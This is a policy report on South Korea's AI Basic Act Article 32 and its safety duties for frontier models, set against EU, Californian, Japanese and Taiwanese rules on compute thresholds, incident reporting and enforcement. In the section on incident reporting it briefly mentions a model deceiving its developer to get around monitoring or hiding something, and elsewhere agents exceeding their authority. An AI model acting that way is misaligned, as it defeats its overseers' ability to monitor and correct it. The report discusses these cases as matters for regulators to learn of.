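The cloud company AWS has praised South Korea for spending the act's first year on guidance instead of punishment, calling it a useful example for regulators elsewhere (심, 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*). AWS sells AI services and would have to comply with stricter enforcement, so its approval is unsurprising. But there is a serious argument for starting with guidance. A start-up will describe its product more frankly to an adviser than to an inspector, and MSIT can use companies' questions to correct its guidelines. Fining companies in February 2026 for misreading rules that were a few weeks old would also have been unfair, particularly when lawyers could not agree on what some of the rules meant.

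On the other hand, a duty without a sanction puts companies that comply at a disadvantage. A start-up that pays for legal advice and labels its images has higher costs than a competitor that ignores the act, and the labels may make its product look less attractive. South Korean civil society groups also object, in Lee's summary, that people harmed by AI get too little protection and that companies face few consequences.

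Neither side can prove its case yet. A good test would be to count how many of a few hundred popular AI services give notice and label their output, once during the grace period and again after it ends. Without such a count, MSIT will have to decide whether to extend the grace period based on the number of enquiries and what companies tell it.

The structure of the act, however, weakens the case for a long grace period. Asia Business Daily reported that in October 2025 the lawmaker Hwang Jeong-a, citing ITIF, asked MSIT for a system that would give companies time to correct a breach before being fined. The act already works this way for labels and high-impact AI, because the ministry has to issue an order before it can impose a fine. Even if the grace period ended tomorrow, companies that misunderstood these difficult rules would get a warning first, though they would still face an investigation.

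The grace period gives companies the most protection from fines for the duties that are easiest to meet. A large foreign company can look up whether it has to appoint a representative, and almost any company can add a notice to its terms of use. MSIT could start enforcing these two duties in January 2027 and keep advising companies on labels and high-impact AI until the Assembly has clarified those rules. This would be close to the phased enforcement Lee recommends and would not require a new law.

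## Where safety obligations for the most advanced models stall

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act is the only article in the three statutes that deals specifically with the most advanced AI. It requires safety measures for what South Korea calls high-performance AI, meaning systems trained with more than a set amount of compute. When the act took effect, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that officials described these duties as a world first. That claim was overstated, because the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models had applied since August 2025. More than ten months after the act took effect, there is no sign that any system has had to comply with Article 32.

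### What Article 32 requires

The developer of a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate its risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). Park lists these as duties of developers, so they should not apply to a start-up that only resells someone else's model.

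Suppose a new model is very good at finding weaknesses in software. The developer would ask whether someone could use it to attack a power grid, let testers try, and then limit what the model will do or who may use it. After release, the developer would watch for attempts to get around those limits. It would report to MSIT but would not need the ministry's approval to release the model.

The act leaves the details to a ministry notice. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the first draft of the notice, from September 2025, required developers to submit their results three months after confirmation (presumably that the system was covered), one month after a major change or the discovery of a new risk, and once a year after that. It also gave them seven days to report a serious incident. A non-binding guideline adds forms, examples and advice on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately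 try to make a system misbehave.

MSIT still did not appear to have adopted the notice by early December 2026. Five days after the act took effect, Cooley expected more detailed rules on high-performance AI. In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on another draft, and BSA responded for the software industry in *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). Article 32 is in force, so the developer of a covered system already has to manage its risks, but no binding rules set the contents or deadline of the developer's report.

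### Reporting an incident

The August draft has much tighter deadlines for incidents than the first one. The developer would report three times:

- within 24 hours of learning of the incident, that it has happened
- within 7 days of that report, what the developer has done so far
- within 15 days, the cause, the scale of the harm, how the developer is removing any remaining risk, and how it will prevent a repeat

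BSA accepts that developers should report grave incidents but considers the draft's definition too broad. The draft defines a risk partly by the likelihood of infringing someone's "fundamental rights", and an incident as a case in which such a risk comes true. The Korean constitution's basic rights include property, privacy and the freedom to choose an occupation. Under this definition, a chatbot that tells a customer something false about a plumber might cause a reportable incident. BSA would limit the duty to specified harms, such as death, serious injury or major damage to property. It also warns that developers could respond to a broad definition by looking for fewer risks.

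That is a good argument for a clearer definition. The complaint about the 24-hour deadline is weaker, because the developer only has to report at first that something has happened, and other companies could use the warning. BSA also wants the clock to start only when the developer has confirmed that the incident is reportable, but the developer would then largely control its own deadline. Fifteen days does look short for a full explanation, and MSIT could accept a provisional report then and a complete one later.

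The draft also does not seem to cover near misses. California's law on frontier AI covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. The Korean draft covers only risks that have come true or serious harm to public safety. A developer that caught its model hiding something would probably not have to report it, even though such an episode may be the most useful warning a government can get about this type of AI.

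### Three conditions at once

The statute mentions only training compute and leaves the number to the decree. The decree sets it at 10²⁶ operations and adds two more conditions. According to Newsis' *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026), the safety duties apply to a system only if it meets all three:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it
- it uses the most advanced AI technology
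- it could have a grave effect on people's basic rights (BSA's version of this condition also mentions life and physical safety)

Together these conditions make Article 32's test circular. The article is meant to make developers find out how dangerous their systems are, but it applies only to a system that already poses a grave risk. A developer that has not looked for the danger can say it knows of none. If it has looked and has reduced the risk, it might argue that its system no longer meets the third condition.

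The EU's AI Act avoids this by presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has the capabilities that create systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission and can then try to show that its model is an exception. In South Korea, it is unclear who, if anyone, has to prove whether a model is covered. Even BSA, which has followed the act since it was a bill, lists the three conditions but later writes that any AI above the compute threshold is covered.

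### How much computing 10²⁶ operations is

For a language model, engineers estimate training compute, the number of operations used in training, with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token, about two to predict the next token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

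A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is six times the EU's threshold but only 60 per cent of South Korea's. To reach the Korean threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 33 trillion tokens, or train a model with about 830 billion parameters on the same data.

| Example | Parameters used for each token | Tokens | Training compute | Above 10²⁵ (EU)? | Above 10²⁶ (South Korea)? |
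|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medium-sized model** | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| **Large model** | 500 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| **The same model with more data** | 500 billion | 35 trillion | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| **Model with 1 trillion parameters that uses a twentieth of them at a time** | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The last row describes a mixture of experts, a common design in which a model uses only a small share of its many parameters for any one token. Its developer therefore needs far less computing than the model's size suggests.

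Besides the formula, the draft guideline that Baker Botts describes lets developers use a statistical estimate or hardware logs, which record how long the chips ran. These methods can give somewhat different answers, so the choice of method could determine whether a model close to the threshold falls above or below it.

Under the August draft of the notice, developers must count the computing used for data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) as well as for the main training run. They may leave out computing that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's abilities, but the draft does not define that phrase. They can probably leave out a failed experiment, but it is less clear how they should treat a long training run if they kept only part of the result.

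### When another company changes the model

A company that makes a "substantial modification" to another company's model, and so brings it within Article 32, would take on all the duties. BSA objects that routine fine-tuning could make an ordinary business responsible for a frontier model. This is unlikely because fine-tuning uses far less compute than the original training. Fine-tuning the model with 500 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10²² operations, a two-thousandth of the original total. A company would have to do this more than 1,300 times to bring the model over the Korean threshold.

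The objection is much stronger for heavy retraining. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the second company would have to assess the risks of the whole system, although it may never have seen the original training data or test results. The first company, which did most of the training, would have no duties under Article 32 because its own model stayed below the threshold.

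BSA would make the second company responsible only for the risks of its own changes. But then nobody would have to assess the original model, even though the finished system is above the threshold. A better rule would keep the second company responsible for the whole system and require the first to give it the relevant test results.

BSA also asks whether the duties attach to models or to systems. One model can run in hundreds of products, and if each product counted as a separate system, MSIT could receive hundreds of reports about the same training run. Attaching the duties to models makes more sense for a rule based on training compute.

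### Whether any model qualifies

In September 2025, officials told journalists that no Korean or foreign model had reached 10²⁶ operations, although they expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Jie reported that the government still believed in January 2026 that no existing model anywhere met the criteria, but did not explain how officials had reached this view.

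The officials who expected developers to cross the 10²⁶ threshold soon may have assumed that better models would need much more computing. If models improve through better algorithms instead, one could be among the best in the world and still fall outside the Korean rule meant for such models. Even a model above the threshold would have to meet the decree's other two conditions for the rule to apply.

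MSIT does not appear to have confirmed any covered systems by early December 2026. Such systems could exist without being confirmed, because the ministry relies on developers to measure their own training compute and has promised to hold back investigations during the grace period. A developer that places its model just below the compute threshold has little reason to expect a check.

### Orders, fines and foreign developers

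As with most duties in the act, MSIT has to order a developer to comply with Article 32 before it can impose a fine.

The order could hurt more than the small fine, because a company with many Korean customers would not want to suspend its service. But because the notice is unfinished, a developer ordered to submit a proper safety report could reply that no binding rule defines one.

Most developers of such models are abroad, so the ministry would deal with their domestic representatives. According to The Asia Business Daily, OpenAI and Google must each appoint one.

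This arrangement works less well for a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. Such a company may earn little from AI services and have no Korean accounts to count as users, even if thousands of Korean businesses run the model on their own computers. If its total sales are also below 1 trillion won, it needs no representative. An order to suspend the service would have no effect either, because other people already have copies of the model. A check before release matters most for these models, but Article 32 doesn't require an authority to carry one out.

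### What the Korean safety institute can do

South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024, before the National Assembly passed the act, as Lee notes in the Stimson Center's paper. It is part of ETRI, a state-funded research institute for electronics and telecommunications. Article 12 of the act gives the safety institute a statutory basis. According to ITIF, its tasks are to analyse risks, develop standards and methods for safety evaluations, and cooperate with other countries.

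These are research tasks, while the power to demand documents and investigate companies belongs to MSIT under Article 40. ITIF wants the National Assembly to amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate systems after their release, which suggests that its current mandate does not clearly cover this. The institute can download and test an open-weight model without asking anyone, but it needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model properly, for example without the filters that customers see.

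The institute has nevertheless tested important Korean and foreign models. It kept the results private for its first year and a half, then decided in June 2026 to publish them gradually, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (2026). Publication could influence developers more than a fine of 30 million won, because business customers may avoid a model with a bad result. But a developer that fears bad publicity may stop cooperating, and the institute has no power of its own to make it continue.

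*AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니* (정, 2026) describes the institute as still building a national system for safety evaluations. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, has broader plans. Before the institute's second anniversary in November 2026, Kim told ZDNet Korea that people with new worries about AI need somewhere to take them, and that even those who never use AI could become its victims (the interview appeared on 19 November). Kim's concern is reasonable, since the act protects users better than everyone else. But answering the public's questions and testing frontier models require different staff, and an institute with limited means would have to divide its resources between them.

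### Japan's plan for frontier AI

Japan's AI Promotion Act doesn't mention advanced models as a category, but the Cabinet's plan of July 2026 uses the phrase "highly capable frontier AI" many times, mostly in connection with cybersecurity. Japan's Cabinet Office treats these models both as a threat, because they can discover unknown weaknesses in software, and as a means of finding and repairing those weaknesses first.

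The plan gives Japan's AI safety institute a larger role. The government wants it to evaluate frontier models for dangers to national security, assess how good they are at cyberattack and defence, and collect information about incidents and vulnerabilities from other countries. The government promises to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute and recruit more technical experts, but gives no staff numbers or budget.

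The plan calls for a mechanism that connects evaluation results to the ministries' rules, guidelines and work. If the institute found that a model could break into hospital networks, the health ministry might warn hospitals and revise its security advice. The plan's chapter on governance does not require the developer to change the model or delay its release. It also does not require developers to give the institute access before release, so the institute will depend on agreements with them.

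No official text seems to confirm some trade press reports that Japan has created a formal designation for "high-impact models", and the governance chapter of the July plan contains no such designation. Until the government publishes such a rule, it is reasonable to assume that none exists. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that Japan has adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI, but the code's title suggests that it covers the whole generative AI business rather than specifically the most capable models.

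The government also cites the arrival of highly capable frontier AI as a reason for its promised review of the AI Promotion Act, so a future amendment could introduce duties covering such models. In the meantime, it plans to cooperate with the models' developers to protect critical systems. This cooperation may give the safety institute better access than a legal duty would have at first. It also gives the government a reason to avoid a dispute with its suppliers.

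### Taiwan's missing regulator

Taiwan's AI Fundamental Act has no rule on advanced models and no compute threshold. The risk framework of July 2026 comes closer to covering such models, because its table of risks includes three of the main worries about frontier models: dangerous capabilities, behaviour that departs from human intentions, and agents that exceed their authority.

Taiwan's framework asks each sector regulator to list and assess the uses of AI in its field. A financial regulator will look at loan scoring and a health regulator at diagnosis. A general-purpose model that could help someone design a dangerous virus belongs to neither field, and no regulator is responsible for assessing the model itself. The Ministry of Digital Affairs could assess such models through its evaluation centre, but developers take part voluntarily. The ministry would need a new mandate, probably in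 a statute, to require a foreign developer to have its model tested.

### Stricter rules in the EU and California

The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* (이 and 남, 2026). The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI built into products to August 2028. But it did not postpone enforcement against developers of general-purpose models. By September, Simmons & Simmons had noted reports that the EU's AI Office was already using its new powers.

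California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It uses the same compute threshold as South Korea's law but not the other two conditions. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, whereas South Korea's Article 32 only requires developers to send their results to the ministry.

| | South Korea | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
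| **Which models** | At least 10²⁶ operations, most advanced technology and a grave risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, unless the developer shows otherwise; the Commission can add others | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| **Incident reports** | First report within 24 hours (draft) | Without undue delay | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| **Maximum fine** | 30 million won (about US$20,000), after an ignored order | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | US$1 million per violation |
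| **Enforcement** | On hold until at least late January 2027 | Since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |

BSA compares the Korean deadlines with an EU rule that gives companies between 2 and 15 days. But that rule covers high-risk systems such as hiring tools, and the EU has a separate rule for the most advanced models. California's rule is the better comparison. Its normal deadline is much longer than the Korean draft's, but both set a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases.

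Koreans get some benefit from these foreign laws. A developer that sells the same model in Seoul and Paris has to assess its risks for the EU anyway, and any safeguards it adds will usually protect Korean users too. The Korean safety institute has prepared a guide to the EU's code of practice for such models (최, 송 and colleagues, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서*). But while the EU's AI Office can ask a developer for its test results and fine it for refusing, MSIT can only hope that the developer shares them. The foreign laws also don't cover a Korean developer that sells only at home.

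More governments are following the EU and California. ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (November 2026) reported that New York had begun to register the companies its AI safety law will cover from 2027. Australia was preparing a law to require risk assessments and incident reports. South Korea passed its rules before most of these governments but may be among the last to apply them.

### For and against compute thresholds

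A developer can calculate before training begins whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because it knows how many chips it has reserved and for how long. It can therefore plan its safety work in advance. Capability tests can be run only once a model exists, and a developer can influence the result by choosing the questions. A high threshold also spares small companies, few of which can afford so much computing, and lets a government with little expertise identify a handful of models that deserve attention. These were good reasons for putting a number into the decree. The number MSIT used came from an American national security memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily.

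ITIF would remove compute from Article 32 because it does not reliably predict risk. Instead, the safety institute would test systems after their release, above all in high-impact sectors, record failures and incidents, and publish its findings. Park's point that the threshold leaves out the computing models use while answering supports ITIF's view that compute is a poor predictor. The threshold also becomes less useful each year as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for the same ability halves every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will need about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029.

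The second part is less convincing for the most dangerous abilities. If a hospital's AI system misses tumours, the fault will show up in use and the hospital can replace the system. But if a model can help attackers break into a power grid, testing it after release may be too late, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. ITIF's proposal would also need an institute with the staff and legal access to test many systems, and South Korea does not yet have one.

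Compute seems most useful as a first filter. MSIT could lower the threshold to the EU's 10²⁵ by decree and drop the other two conditions, so that every developer above the threshold had to report its own risk assessment. These reports would give the ministry evidence about which models are dangerous, instead of the ministry needing that evidence before the duty applies. Developers of some harmless models would also have to file one report for each model. A lower threshold would still miss small models with dangerous abilities, so a government also needs some way to designate individual models.

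### The Korean bill on high-risk models

On 3 August 2026, Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine other lawmakers introduced a bill that would let the state designate individual AI models. According to 안, the state would designate and then manage models that might seriously endanger national security or public safety. The sponsors argue that powerful new models have made such threats real, and that the present act has only general rules on high-impact AI and no proper system for managing high-risk models or responding to the cyberthreats they create.

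This overlooks Article 32, which was meant to be that system. The mistake is understandable, since lawmakers had seen no developer comply with the article and no ministry apply it. Designation would let the state act on what a model can do, even if the model falls below 10²⁶ operations. It would also end the circular test, provided officials carried out or ordered the evaluation themselves.

안's report does not describe what a designated developer would have to do, who would test the model or how the developer could appeal. Whether the bill is an improvement depends on these details. Officials who cannot examine a closed model would have to base the designation on press reports and the developer's own statements. A bill that lets the state designate developers therefore also needs to empower the safety institute to test models. Foreign developers might resist testing, or release their best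 models later in South Korea than elsewhere.

The government has shown little wish to slow developers down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outsiders evaluate AI each time it reached a certain level of ability. Newsis saw some similarity to Article 32, but a Korean developer reports to MSIT and does not have to wait for an evaluation. Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과* (2026) reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon responded to the debate by calling for responsible development rather than a slower pace. *AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'* (정, 2026) calls the Korean answer "safe acceleration", meaning that the country should improve its safety technology while it tries to catch up with the United States and China.

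Designation does not have to conflict with that aim. Most Korean developers are still trying to catch up, so a rule for the few most dangerous models would at first apply mainly to foreign companies. But the government would have to spend money on testing and accept disputes with the American firms whose models Korean businesses use. MSIT could include designation in its own amendment, since BSA says the ministry's working group is expected to consider whether compute is still the right criterion. If the group keeps the three conditions and the Assembly leaves the bill in committee, MSIT could end the grace period in 2027 without Article 32 applying to any system.
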